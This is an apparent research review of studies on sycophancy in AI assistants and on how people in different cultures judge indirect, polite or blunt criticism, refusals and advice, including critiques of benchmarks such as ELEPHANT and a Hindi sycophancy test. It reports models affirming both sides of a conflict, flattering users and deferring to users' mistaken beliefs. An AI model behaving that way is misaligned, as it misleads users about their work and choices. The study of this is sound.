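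To measure moral sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which readers had sided with the writer and used GPT-4o to retell each from the other party's point of view. On average, models told both parties that they weren't at fault in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B. These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat, because a person who heard each side separately might also agree with both, especially if the retelling left out the worst details.

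The data that developers use to train reward models may be part of the cause. In three sets of human and automated preferences, 58% of the preferred responses to advice requests were indirect, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. In a fourth set, which Anthropic made to train helpful and harmless assistants, the figures were 47% and 41%. These gaps are much smaller than the one between models and people, so either training amplifies them or other causes contribute.

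### Is indirect advice a fault?

Models differ from people most in indirectness, which is also the hardest result to interpret. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, defined indirect language as hedging, expressing uncertainty and "presenting suggestions rather than commands". By that definition, "you might want to talk to her" counts as sycophantic, although English speakers easily recognize it as advice. It resembles the conventionally indirect requests that Blum-Kulka's raters found most polite, and Pizziconi's Japanese example of a criticism phrased as a question.

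The human answers are also an odd standard of good advice. One person asked what to do about a wife who had left and now wanted to come back. A human adviser said they would "kick her to the curb", while GPT-4o listed things to consider, which counts as indirect. When Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be more direct, it answered "Do not take your wife back", and its rate of indirectness across the advice requests fell from 78 points above the human rate to 14 points below. The new answer is clearer, but an assistant that knows a marriage only from one partner's message has good reason to be unsure, and a hedge may express that doubt rather than protect anyone's face.

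Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that indirectness "may align with politeness norms in some cultures" and reduce clarity in others, and they use the human answers as a practical baseline, not an ideal. They add that Reddit reflects Western, particularly American, norms, that they tested only English, and that critics consider theories of face ethnocentric. They still want to measure these behaviours because a user who sees a single response can't tell whether the assistant affirms everyone. That is a good reason to count indirect responses, but not to call all of them sycophantic.

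They also tested whether the scores merely reflect cultural norms. In a small test, they added a line to the prompts saying the user came from the United States, Britain, Germany or China, and the scores stayed about the same. This suggests that the models didn't adapt to the user's country, but it doesn't show how a Chinese reader would understand the advice.

Another check was whether models were indirect with both parties to a conflict, which happened 41% of the time. Cheng and colleagues argue that comparing the two sides controls for norms. This works for verdicts, because a model that tells both parties they are right has no consistent view of the conflict. But a tactful person would be indirect with both parties, so the comparison doesn't control for norms of indirectness.

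The most useful check for other cultures is whether a model sides with both people in a dispute. Cheng and colleagues used 858 stories from 75 countries in which somebody breaks a social norm, such as one about gifts or greetings. They asked each model whether the person who broke the norm was being reasonable, and separately whether the person who took offence was. The answer to both questions was yes in 50% of the stories for GPT-4o, 43% for GPT-5 and 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No norm of politeness requires an assistant to do this. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), which compares chat apps with the interfaces that programmers use, similarly treats moral sycophancy as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because siding with both opponents requires inconsistent judgements.

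### Softening a judgement and changing it

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to check her report. The third section contradicts the second, and she has to fix this before she submits it. The assistant could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | Manner | What Ana learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Section three contradicts section two. Fix it before you submit." | Blunt | The problem and how serious it is |
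| "You've done the hard part. Section three still contradicts section two, so please fix that before you submit." | Warm | The same |
| "It might be worth another look at how sections two and three fit together." | Indirect | It depends on how she reads such remarks |
| "The sections complement each other nicely." | Flattering | Something false |

The flattering response replaces the judgement that the warm one only softens. Culture matters most for the indirect response. If Ana is used to hearing criticism this way, she will open the report at once. Otherwise, she may take the remark as an optional suggestion and submit the report as it is. Researchers can't tell which will happen by counting hedges, but they could show the response to people like Ana and ask what the assistant had found and whether it needed fixing.

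*FIGS* (2026), a newer test of sycophancy, criticizes ELEPHANT on similar grounds. ELEPHANT's validation score counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent response. When *FIGS* varied the style of delivery, ELEPHANT's framing score was high for correct responses as well as flattering ones. *FIGS* also included deliberately cold responses, which passed ELEPHANT but mostly failed the newer test's own check for appropriate validation. A developer could therefore improve an assistant's ELEPHANT scores by making it colder but no more truthful.

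### What sounds sycophantic to raters?

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked people instead of starting from a theory of face. In three studies, a total of 877 raters each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and said how far they agreed with statements about the chatbot. The researchers began with 30 statements on nine themes, one of which was hedging, and kept the eight that worked best together. These fell into three groups:

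- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported the user's view, and didn't disagree or question the user's assumptions.
- **Obsequiousness:** it flattered the user excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- **Excitement:** it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage with the user.

None of the eight statements is about hedging. This suggests that raters don't automatically treat indirectness as part of sycophancy, but it is far from proof. The conversations were designed to vary in how empathetic the chatbot was, or in whether it flattered or challenged the user, but not in how much it hedged, so statements about hedging had little chance to stand out.

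The scale distinguishes chatbots told to flatter from those told to challenge. In the second study, chatbots instructed to agree with and flatter the user averaged 4.09 out of 5, and those instructed to challenge the user averaged 2.70. Raters who found a chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic. The parts of the scale correlated differently with trust. Raters trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the second and third studies) and excited ones more (0.24 and 0.25).

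But the scale doesn't measure whether the user was right. A chatbot gets the same marks for agreement whether the plan it endorses is sensible or terrible. The raters were also judging other people's conversations with chatbots, and Rehani and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to notice when you receive it yourself.

Three automated judges also told the two kinds of chatbot apart, but exaggerated the difference. People in the second study rated the flattering chatbots 3.93 for excitement and the challenging ones 3.51. GPT-4, which rated a larger set of conversations from the same source, gave them 4.92 and 2.76. An automated judge can evidently rank two such chatbots correctly and still misjudge how different they seem to people.

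### Does politeness make criticism easier to accept?

Softening may even help a criticism get through. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested this with 158 people in the United States, who played characters about to act against their own good intentions. One character, for example, had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but was now planning a fast-food dinner. Participants told a chatbot about the plan, and it tried to change their minds in one of three styles. These are examples of how each style began:

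- **Direct:** "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese."
- **Polite:** "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal"
- **Verbal leakage:** "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle."

In verbal leakage, the chatbot seems to let its real opinion slip before it corrects itself and makes a gentler suggestion. Each participant saw one style in two scenarios, one about their own life and one about society, such as whether to vote. They rated the messages from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how the messages affected their plans. A researcher who didn't know which style each person had seen sorted these descriptions.

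| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would change the plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Message had no effect | 52% | 27% | 40% |

Politeness reduced reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to restrict your freedom. This urge is what you would expect from a threat to negative face. One participant who encountered the direct chatbot wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that it was right. Verbal leakage struck some people as funny and human, but it felt about as threatening as the direct style. But many people found the polite chatbot bland, and some wanted it to be firmer.

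The polite messages made suggestions rather than giving commands, so ELEPHANT would probably count many of them as indirect. But participants were three times as likely to say they would change their plans after a polite message as after a direct one. Indirectness seems to have helped the advice succeed in this setting.

The comparison somewhat favors the polite messages, because the direct ones were bare orders. The polite ones often added a reason, such as the participant's health or carbon footprint, and people may have responded to the reason as much as to the politeness. Even the polite messages scored below the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale, and participants did not have to give up a real dinner.

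More importantly, the participants already knew from the scenario what they were supposed to do, so a gentle nudge was enough to remind them. Ana doesn't know that her report contradicts itself, and she may not learn it from a nudge. The experiment shows that politeness can make people more willing to accept a message they already understand, but not that it is a good way to tell them something new. When the user doesn't know about a problem, an assistant would do better to state it plainly and be polite in the rest of the response.

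### Do models give way more in some languages?

So far, all of this evidence comes from English. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026) adapts an English test in which a user states a belief and asks a question, and the model chooses between two fixed answers, one that agrees with the user and one that is accurate or better reasoned. For example, if a user believes that the capital of India is Mumbai, the model can either agree or say that it is New Delhi. Because the answers are fixed, the test measures whether a model changes its judgement, not whether it softens its wording.

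Four small, openly available models answered 50 questions in each language. All of them sided with the user more often in Hindi.

| Model | English | Hindi, culturally adapted | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0% | 16% | 16 points |
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 18% | 14 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 21.7% | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% | 16% | 12 points |

The rise could come from the Hindi language or from the cultural adaptation of the questions. To separate the two, Sattigeri also gave the Qwen model a literal Hindi translation. The model sided with the user 2% of the time on the literal version, so translation accounted for 2 points of the rise and adaptation for the other 14.

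The adaptation was mostly a change to more formal Hindi, so this is weaker evidence that culture matters than it first appears. In several questions, *mujhe lagta hai* ("I think") became *mera manna hai*, a more formal "I believe". Some questions didn't change at all. The result therefore suggests that one model gave way more when the user spoke formally, but the reason is unclear. Sattigeri describes the formal wording as more deferential in one example and more confident in another, and giving way to polite users is a different problem from giving way to confident ones.

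The numbers are also fragile. With 50 questions, 14 points is seven answers, and the margin of error runs from 4 to 26 points. In one question, the user correctly says that India has 28 states, and the supposedly sycophantic answer differs mainly in leaving out the union territories. Llama's 21.7% isn't a possible share of 50 answers. The figures for how well human annotators agreed with the intended answers can't be an independent check, because for each model they are exactly 100% minus its sycophancy rate.

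A model may also choose the wrong answer because it is weak in a language, without deferring to anyone. The literal translation is some evidence against this explanation for Qwen, which chose the user's side only once in ordinary Hindi. But Sattigeri didn't give that translation to the other three models, so poor Hindi could explain much of their rise.

Researchers could separate weakness from sycophancy by first asking each question without the user's opinion. If a model answers New Delhi at first but switches to Mumbai for a user who believes the answer is Mumbai, the user's opinion caused the error. If it answers Mumbai both times, the error comes from weakness. The distinction matters more for advice than for factual questions, and advice is where Qwen's and Mistral's rates rose most, by 20 and 25 points. Advice often has no single right answer, so researchers would need to present the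 model with users who hold opposite opinions and check whether it agrees with both, as ELEPHANT does with the two sides of a quarrel.

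## Do people from different cultures judge the same response differently?

Sattigeri's Hindi test compared how models behave in two languages. To learn whether people from different cultures judge a response differently, researchers have to show the same response to people from each culture. They have done this with criticism, bad news and advice that contradicts the listener, but the speaker was usually a person or a robot. There is still very little evidence about refusals written by AI assistants.

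### One criticism in five wordings

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*. They gave 24 raters from eight countries the same short English conversations and asked them to choose the most appropriate of five replies.

With advice from four professors who study culture, the researchers picked six situations in which typical behaviour varies between countries, such as giving critical feedback, offering food and talking about one's own achievements. Each situation has its own scale of style, such as polite to rude for critical feedback and proud to humble for talk about achievements. The researchers combined the situations with eight relationships, including boss and employee, neighbours, and husband and wife, to make 48 conversations. OpenAI's o3 model wrote an opening line and five replies for each. The researchers checked all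 240 replies and edited about 30.

Eight of the conversations are about critical feedback. In one, an employee asks the boss for thoughts on a slide deck that has too much text and no clear visuals.

| Reply | How the boss describes the deck | What the employee has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It "might benefit" from changes, "if possible" | Perhaps nothing |
| 2 | It "could be improved", "if you don't mind" | Improve it, probably |
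| 3 | It is "too heavy on text" | Make "some revisions" |
| 4 | It is "overloaded with text" | "Redo" it |
| 5 | It is "horribly text-cluttered" | Revise it "right away" |

The right-hand column suggests that the five replies differ in the boss's judgement of the deck as well as in wording, although Havaldar and colleagues told the raters that the replies convey the same idea in different styles. The first reply makes the changes sound optional, while the fourth asks the employee to start again. A rater who chose the fourth may like blunt bosses or may think such a bad deck needs redoing. A cleaner test would have the boss ask for the same amount of work in all five.

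The choices are also limited. In all five, the boss criticizes the deck on record. None begins with praise or only hints at the problem, so someone who expects a considerate boss to do either could only pick the least bad one.

Havaldar and colleagues found that Dutch raters favoured directness and Japanese raters favoured very polite replies, as earlier research would suggest. Nigerian raters preferred hosts who insist that guests accept food and gifts, whatever their relationship. The replies American raters chose disclosed more about the speaker's feelings than those chosen by raters from any other country, especially at work and in everyday encounters.

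Indian raters preferred expressions of gratitude at work, but within the family they preferred speakers who simply expected help. Havaldar and colleagues connect the family preference with the strong sense of duty in Indian families. This is similar to Spencer-Oatey's point about rights, since people don't need to thank someone for what that person owes them. Indian raters' preferences therefore depend on the relationship, and nobody knows whether they would judge an AI assistant as a colleague or as a family member.

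These differences come from three raters per country. If one of the three had picked reply 5 instead of reply 2, the country's average would have moved by one point on a five-point scale. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and recommend a larger study. The raters also weren't typical of their countries. All three Americans, two of the three Chinese raters and two of the three Koreans were volunteers at the researchers' American university. The Japanese raters came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and they judged English sentences. English lacks the formal and casual verb endings that a Japanese boss would use to show much of the relationship.

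The instructions may also have encouraged stereotypes. Raters had to think about the culture they grew up in and pick the most appropriate reply for it. A Dutch rater could choose a blunt reply because the Dutch are known for bluntness, and still feel hurt if her own boss said it. Raters were reporting a norm, whereas a person who scores an assistant's response usually reports a preference. The speakers in all 48 conversations are also people rather than AI assistants. The same is true of the senders of the drafted replies that Chinese and Japanese speakers ranked for *PragAlign* (2026).

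### How many of the five replies are correct?

Havaldar and colleagues also used the raters' choices to test language models. They didn't want to treat one style as the only right answer, so they worked out a range of acceptable styles for each conversation and country:

**accepted range = mean of the raters' choices ± 0.674 × standard deviation**

In a bell-shaped distribution, this range covers the middle half. They then rounded both ends to whole numbers and counted every reply in the range as correct. In their example, a range from 1.25 to 2.67 rounds to 1 to 3, so replies 1, 2 and 3 are correct.

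Suppose three raters choose replies 2, 3 and 3. The mean is 2.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the range runs from 2.35 to 2.98. Its endpoints round to 2 and 3, so two of the five replies count as correct. The table shows what happens as raters disagree more.

| Raters' choices | Accepted range | Correct replies | Chance that a guess is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 to 3.00 | 3 | 20% |
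| 2, 3, 3 | 2.35 to 2.98 | 2 and 3 | 40% |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.90 to 4.10 | 2, 3 and 4 | 60% |
| 1, 1, 5 | 1.06 to 3.60 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 80% |

A model that guesses therefore does better where the raters disagree. The third row is also odd because two of the three raters chose replies 1 and 5, which count as wrong, while nobody chose replies 2 and 4, which count as right. The rule assumes that if some people like one end of the scale and others like the opposite end, they will all accept the middle. This may be false for criticism, since a rater who wants tact and a rater who wants bluntness could both dislike a reply that is a little rude and a little vague.

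The effect on scores can be large. If three raters picked replies at random, a model that also picked at random would be correct a little over half the time. A model that always picked reply 3 would be correct about 82% of the time, with no information about any country. Real raters surely agree more than random ones, so the actual score for guessing is probably lower. Havaldar and colleagues don't report that score, though it matters for interpreting the scores of the five models they tested.

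| Country | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64% | 56% and 71% |
| Netherlands | 64% | 56% and 73% |
| Nigeria | 59% | 54% and 60% |
| Mexico | 56% | 46% and 67% |
| China | 56% | 48% and 65% |
| South Korea | 52% | 48% and 56% |
| Japan | 52% | 46% and 60% |
| India | 49% | 44% and 54% |

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models handle Western norms best. They may be right, since the two highest averages are for the United States and the Netherlands. But the gap between the United States and India is only about seven conversations out of 48. If the American raters disagreed with one another more than the Indian raters did, the American ranges would be wider, and every model would score higher there even if it understood both countries' norms equally well. Reporting the score expected from guessing in each country would show how much of the gap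 reflects a difference in understanding.

The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also now have successors. They only had to pick a numbered reply for a named country. An assistant that picks the right criticism from a list may still write a different one when a user asks for feedback.

### A robot with bad news

Fischer and Depka Prondzinska (2020), in *Experimental Contrastive Pragmatics Using Robots*, tested unwelcome messages from a machine. One of them grew up in Germany, and at their Danish university's IT desk they had heard Danish staff say "we can't help you" where a German would expect "I'm sorry, but". They wondered whether Danes and Germans really differ in how they deliver bad news.

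They began with a written test like those used to study refusals. University employees in Denmark, and German friends and colleagues, wrote what they would say to someone whose train was two hours late, or who wanted a chocolate the shop had run out of. Both groups sometimes apologized, but the Danes more often just stated the facts.

The researchers then made videos of a small robot giving bad news. Participants first chose one of four kinds of chocolate, imagining that they would get a year's supply. The robot told them that their choice was not available because of a technical problem, and that they would have to pick another. Half the participants heard only this, while the other half heard a version with "I'm really sorry", "unfortunately", "I'm afraid" and a final "sorry!" added. Everyone then rated the robot from 1 to 7 on six qualities. The 372 people who finished the survey included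 196 native speakers of German, 55 of English and 40 of Danish.

This message resembles an assistant's refusal for lack of ability, since it blames a technical fault and doesn't criticize the user.

On average, participants rated the apologetic robot as friendlier, warmer, more polite and more engaging. The plain version's ratings for friendliness and politeness appeared to suffer most among Danes, even though the messages Danes had written themselves suggested they would mind it least. People who seldom apologize when giving bad news may still like to hear an apology. If so, a developer can't work out how Danish users want to be refused from how Danes refuse others.

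Groups judge *wording* differently, though, only if a change in wording shifts their scores by different amounts. Suppose Germans give the plain robot 4 and the apologetic one 5, and Danes give them 3 and 4. The Danes score both robots lower, perhaps because of their response style, but the apology adds one point in each group. If the Danes had given 3 and 5, the apology would have added two points for them and only one for the Germans, so the groups would have judged the wording differently.

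Fischer and Depka Prondzinska report testing whether the apology had an effect and whether the language groups differed, but not whether the apology's effect differed between groups. Their finding about the Danes therefore rests on comparing averages in charts, with only 40 Danes. They also conclude that Danes hear an apology as a sign of formality, but the Danes' formality ratings differed from the other groups' with or without the apology, so the apology can't fully explain the difference.

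Recruitment is another problem, because the researchers found some of the German speakers through a mailing list for people who analyse conversations professionally, and looked for English speakers among students at Cornell University. The participants also weren't really expecting any chocolate. The experiment is fairly good evidence that speakers of several languages like a robot better when it apologises for bad news, but weak evidence that the size of this effect differs between languages.

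### Criticism in three national styles

In a second experiment, Fischer and Depka Prondzinska studied criticism. They first had people in Denmark, Germany and Poland ask friends and relatives what they thought of two business ideas. Most people liked the first, a service that brings people together to share meals, but not the second, a shop selling clothes for cats.

The Germans tended to criticize the cat shop openly and discuss the facts, and sometimes used words that strengthened the criticism. The Danes always softened their criticism, presented it as a personal opinion and often left it off record. The Poles never criticized on record. There were only about six speakers per country, so these are patterns in a few conversations more than national styles.

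The researchers wrote praise and criticism in each of the three styles, all in English. In an online survey, 236 Danes, Germans and Poles did two short leadership exercises with no obvious answers. In a video, the robot praised everyone for the first exercise and criticized everyone for the second. Participants then rated the robot.

All three groups, including the Germans, reacted worst to the German-style criticism. The Danes gave it the lowest ratings for motivation, friendliness, politeness and empathy. The Polish style got similar and fairly positive ratings from all three groups. The Danish style did about equally well in all three countries on most qualities, although Germans found it less motivating.

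The groups differed in how much they disliked the blunt style, but agreed that it was the worst. People also didn't always prefer the style of their own country. Germans, for instance, found the Danish-style praise more motivating and empathetic than Danes did. This doesn't fit well with the common advice to match an assistant's manner to how people in a country talk.

The comparison has a flaw. Each participant heard praise in one style and criticism in another, in fixed pairs. Everyone who heard the German-style criticism had just heard Danish-style praise, while the Danish-style criticism always came after Polish-style praise. A sudden change of manner may have made the German-style criticism sound harsher than it would have by itself. The styles also differed in several ways at once, including humour, directness and whether the speaker gave a personal opinion, so it isn't clear which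 difference people disliked.

The ratings also covered only how the robot came across. Nobody asked participants what they thought they had done wrong, so an off-record criticism could get good ratings because people missed it, as with Zheng's partial compliance.

### Advice that contradicts the listener

In 2009, Rau, Li and Li compared how German and Chinese participants responded to a robot that gave advice either explicitly or implicitly. The Chinese participants liked the implicit style more than the Germans did, and were more likely to accept implicit advice. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how they took explicit advice. The researchers concluded that people prefer robots that communicate in the style they are used to from other people.

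*When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar experiment with Chinese and American participants, which measured how often people changed their decisions after hearing the robot's recommendations. The implicit style helped the robot more with Chinese participants than with Americans. Unlike the chocolate experiment, this one compared how much the wording changed each group's behaviour, and its measure doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale.

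The task they developed makes the result more relevant to unwelcome messages than the word "advice" suggests. *Effects of communication styles on acceptance of recommendations in intercultural collaboration* (Li, Rau and colleagues, 2014) later used a version in which participants planned a chicken farm on a university campus. They made six decisions, such as which breed to keep and what soil to use, and then received an adviser's recommendations. The researchers counted changes only where the adviser had disagreed with the participant's initial choice.

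Explicit advice took the form "I think we should choose..., because...", and implicit advice took the form "if we choose..., the problem would be...". The implicit form leaves the participant to infer the right choice, but it identifies a problem, so it is much more useful than a vague remark such as "it might be worth another look". An assistant that used this form would still tell the user what was wrong.

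In this later experiment, participants thought their advice came from human advisers, but an experimenter sent everyone the same prepared text messages under different names. The participants were 48 Chinese students and 16 exchange students from each of the United States, Germany and South Korea, all at one university in China.

Chinese participants trusted the implicit adviser more than Americans and Germans did, and were more satisfied and more willing to work with the adviser again. Koreans accepted explicit advice more often than the Chinese did, and thought better of the explicit adviser. In a questionnaire about whether people should read between the lines, the Koreans averaged 4.25 out of 7, close to the Americans' 4.31 and well below the Chinese average of 4.87. The Germans averaged 3.71. These students didn't fit Hall's distinction, which would usually group China and Korea together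 as high-context cultures.

The experiment's focus on cooperation between cultures also weakens the comparison, because the Chinese and foreign participants were judging advisers of different supposed nationalities. Chinese participants believed their adviser was American, German or Korean, while the foreign students believed theirs was Chinese. Perhaps people welcome a hint from a foreigner they expect to be blunt. Each adviser also used only one style, so only eight Americans, eight Germans and eight Koreans received implicit advice.

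Together, the three experiments are the best evidence that culture affects how people respond to disagreement. They compared the same two forms of wording across groups, and Chinese participants responded better to the implicit form each time. But they provide little evidence about today's assistants, because the robots gave a few fixed recommendations and the two robot experiments took place more than 15 years ago, when few people had talked to a machine that could reply. The effect may also depend on the task. In *Explicit, Neutral, or Implicit*, Sanoubari and Young showed Indian and American viewers a video of three robots and found a link between culture and preferred style for one task, the care of older adults.

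### Does a friendlier chatbot please people everywhere?

The largest experiments with real chatbots varied the chatbots' general manner but did not test refusals, criticism or disagreement. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 3,500 people chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food.

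In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to the same version of the chatbot and rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil averaged 3.98. People in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea averaged 3.29. Because Japan and South Korea are in the second group, the split doesn't follow the usual division between East and West.

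In the second study, the researchers changed the chatbot in two ways for 2,400 people in six countries.

| What changed | Machine-like version | Humanlike version |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Robot emoji as its picture, steady quick replies, neutral tone | Human emoji and a local first name, varying speed and length, casual language and emojis |
| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, asks follow-up questions, adapts to the user's style |

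Each participant met one of the four combinations, then answered questions about the chatbot and played a game for money. Everyone started with 100 points and could send some to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever a participant sent, and the chatbot decided how much to give back, so sending more points was a sign of trust.

Across all six countries, people who used the version humanlike in both respects rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike than those who used the plainest version. They also sent more messages, but they didn't trust it with more points. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues state in their summary that the humanlike design made the chatbot seem more human in all the countries, but their detailed results show a significant increase only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, not in Egypt, India or Japan.

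Responses differed most between Brazil and Japan. Humanlike versions of the chatbot made Brazilians more eager to use it again, more inclined to see it as a friend and, by their own account, more trusting. In Japan, one version had the opposite effect on all three. It had humanlike features such as casual language and emojis, but it stuck to the facts and lacked warmth.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users are familiar with humanlike machines and quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. The chatbot's casual language may be a simpler explanation. Seaborn's Japanese participants usually imagined an ideal assistant that stayed formal even if the user didn't. A chatbot that chats like a friend but shows no warmth is overfamiliar without the friendliness that might make up for it. The experiment can't show whether casual language was the cause, because the chatbot that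 used it also had a name, a human picture and uneven response times.

The country results need caution for other reasons too. The researchers estimated six outcomes for three humanlike versions in six countries, which makes 108 estimates. About five of these would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. Each version had only about 100 people per country, enough to detect a fairly large effect but not a small one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and caution against drawing firm conclusions about any country from them.

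It is also hard to keep the response the same with a live chatbot. GPT-4o got its instructions in English and wrote in six languages. If it sounded charming in Portuguese and stilted in Japanese, Brazilians and Japanese people could have reacted differently because they had read different things. Showing everyone a fixed conversation avoids this, but people then judge a conversation they didn't take part in.

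In *AI chatbots in mental Health*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 394 people in the United States and 401 in China read conversations in which somebody asks ChatGPT about anxiety or depression. The researchers varied whether ChatGPT used emojis, whether the person shared painful feelings or asked practical questions, and whether the conversation stopped after one answer or continued. Participants rated the quality of the information, the emotional support, and how likely they were to use such a chatbot.

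Petrova (2026) reports in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* that emojis led Americans to rate the information lower. Emojis also made Americans less willing to use the chatbot when the person in the conversation had shared painful feelings. Americans preferred the longer conversations on every measure. None of the three changes made a noticeable difference to the Chinese ratings.

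Many of the Chinese users' ratings were at the top of the scale, so these users may care how a chatbot talks even though their ratings don't show it. On a scale that stops at 7, a reader who would give the plain version a 9 and the one with emojis an 8 has to give both a 7. Asking her to rank the two versions would have revealed her preference.

The high ratings may reflect a general liking for the technology. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed about a million social media discussions and found that Chinese users wrote about such systems positively, while Americans were more ambivalent. In the 2010 robot experiment, however, Chinese participants were more negative about the robot and relied less on its advice. Attitudes may have changed since, or people may feel differently about chatbots and robots. In either case, researchers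 can easily mistake a country's general opinion of a technology for an opinion about its manner.

Lee and colleagues gave the Chinese participants translations of ChatGPT's English answers, because ChatGPT tended to write longer answers in Chinese. Three native Mandarin speakers checked the translations. This kept the content the same for both groups, but the Chinese participants never judged what ChatGPT would have written in Chinese.

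### How much do people in one country differ?

The largest survey suggests that tastes vary within each country, which comparisons between countries can obscure. The survey was about values more than manner. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples chosen to represent each country's population.

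Each participant read 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose the best of four responses to each. The researchers prepared three of the responses, two leaning towards opposite values and one balanced. The fourth was a model's ordinary answer. Most requests tested either the contrast between religious or traditional values and secular ones, or the contrast between security and self-expression. For example, one response to someone grieving might mention the comfort of faith, and another might mention that healing takes time.

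In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial number leaned each way on both contrasts. Knowing only that a user was Brazilian would therefore be little help in predicting which response that person wanted.

Some of this spread is probably noise. About 70% of the requests tested these two contrasts, so if those requests were split evenly between them, a participant's position on each depended on about seven choices. A person with no leaning could easily end up on one side by chance. Still, the pattern fits the Persian and English ratings of the rude waiter, which also varied widely within each group.

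Zhang and colleagues also asked 21 language models to answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a position that matched only 41% of the participants. Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown, so this narrow range limits what developers can learn from them. When the researchers took four separate answers from a model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model for four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

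The same problem probably affects manner. None of the refusals that Li, Wang and colleagues collected contained a hedge. If raters in Tokyo, Amsterdam and Lagos compared two of those refusals, a rater who wanted a more tentative one would have no way to show it. Raters in the three cities could then appear to agree because none of them was offered a tentative refusal. Researchers could easily avoid this by asking a model for several refusals in deliberately different manners.

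Zhang and colleagues used their method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They built it to capture differences in values, but it could also show differences in how people judge manner. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 requests. People explained their choice in their own words for 44% of the comparisons. One person liked a response for its "measured advice". Researchers could search these explanations for complaints that a response was cold, preachy or evasive, and check whether these are more common in some countries than others.

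## When do different ratings show different norms?

Suppose researchers show the same two refusals to raters in two countries. One is soft ("I'm sorry, I'm not able to write that for you") and the other is blunt ("No, I won't write that"). The raters score each from 1 for very rude to 7 for very polite, and these are the invented averages:

| | Soft refusal | Blunt refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
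| Group A | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Group B | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The obvious conclusion is that softening matters less to group B. But several other things could produce the same numbers:

- Group B may feel exactly as group A does, but avoid the ends of the scale.
- If group B read a translation, the translator may have made the blunt refusal milder.
- The groups may have understood the question differently. In terms of Leech's two senses of "polite", one group may have scored how courteous the words are, and the other how well they suit the occasion.
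- The researchers may have recruited students in one country and office workers in the other.
- If there were only a few raters, the gap may depend on which individuals happened to take part.

### What a scoring habit can explain

A rater in group B could share group A's opinions and still produce group B's scores if she divided each of group A's scores by 3 and then added 3. The 6 would become a 5, and the 3 would become a 4. A 1 would become 3.3 and a 7 would become 5.3, so after rounding she would use only 3, 4 and 5. This habit would be extreme, but it is consistent with the table.

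Now suppose that everyone in group B gives the soft refusal 4 and the blunt one 5. A rater's habit of squeezing, stretching or shifting the scale can change the size of a gap but not which response scores higher, as long as she still gives higher scores to responses she finds more polite. Response style therefore can't explain the reversal, though a bad translation or a misunderstood question could.

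This argument works for each individual rater, but it can fail for averages. Suppose group B has five raters who disagree:

| | Five raters' scores | Average | Average if a 7 counts as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft refusal | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Blunt refusal | 3, 3, 3, 7, 7 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The blunt refusal has the higher average, although three of the five raters prefer the soft one. The last column assumes that the three steps from 4 to 7 together equal one step lower down the scale. This keeps the scores in the same order but gives the soft refusal the higher average. The medians stay at 4 for the soft refusal and 3 for the blunt one.

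Kaiser and Lepinteur (*Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, 2025) examined how often this could happen in real research. They reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing, a subject that also relies on rating scales. They could reverse about 60% of the results by rescaling the ratings without changing their order. When they allowed only rescalings close to how people in their experiments used scales, the figure fell to about 25%. Researchers who compare politeness ratings can avoid the problem by also reporting how many raters preferred each response.

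### How much do scoring habits differ?

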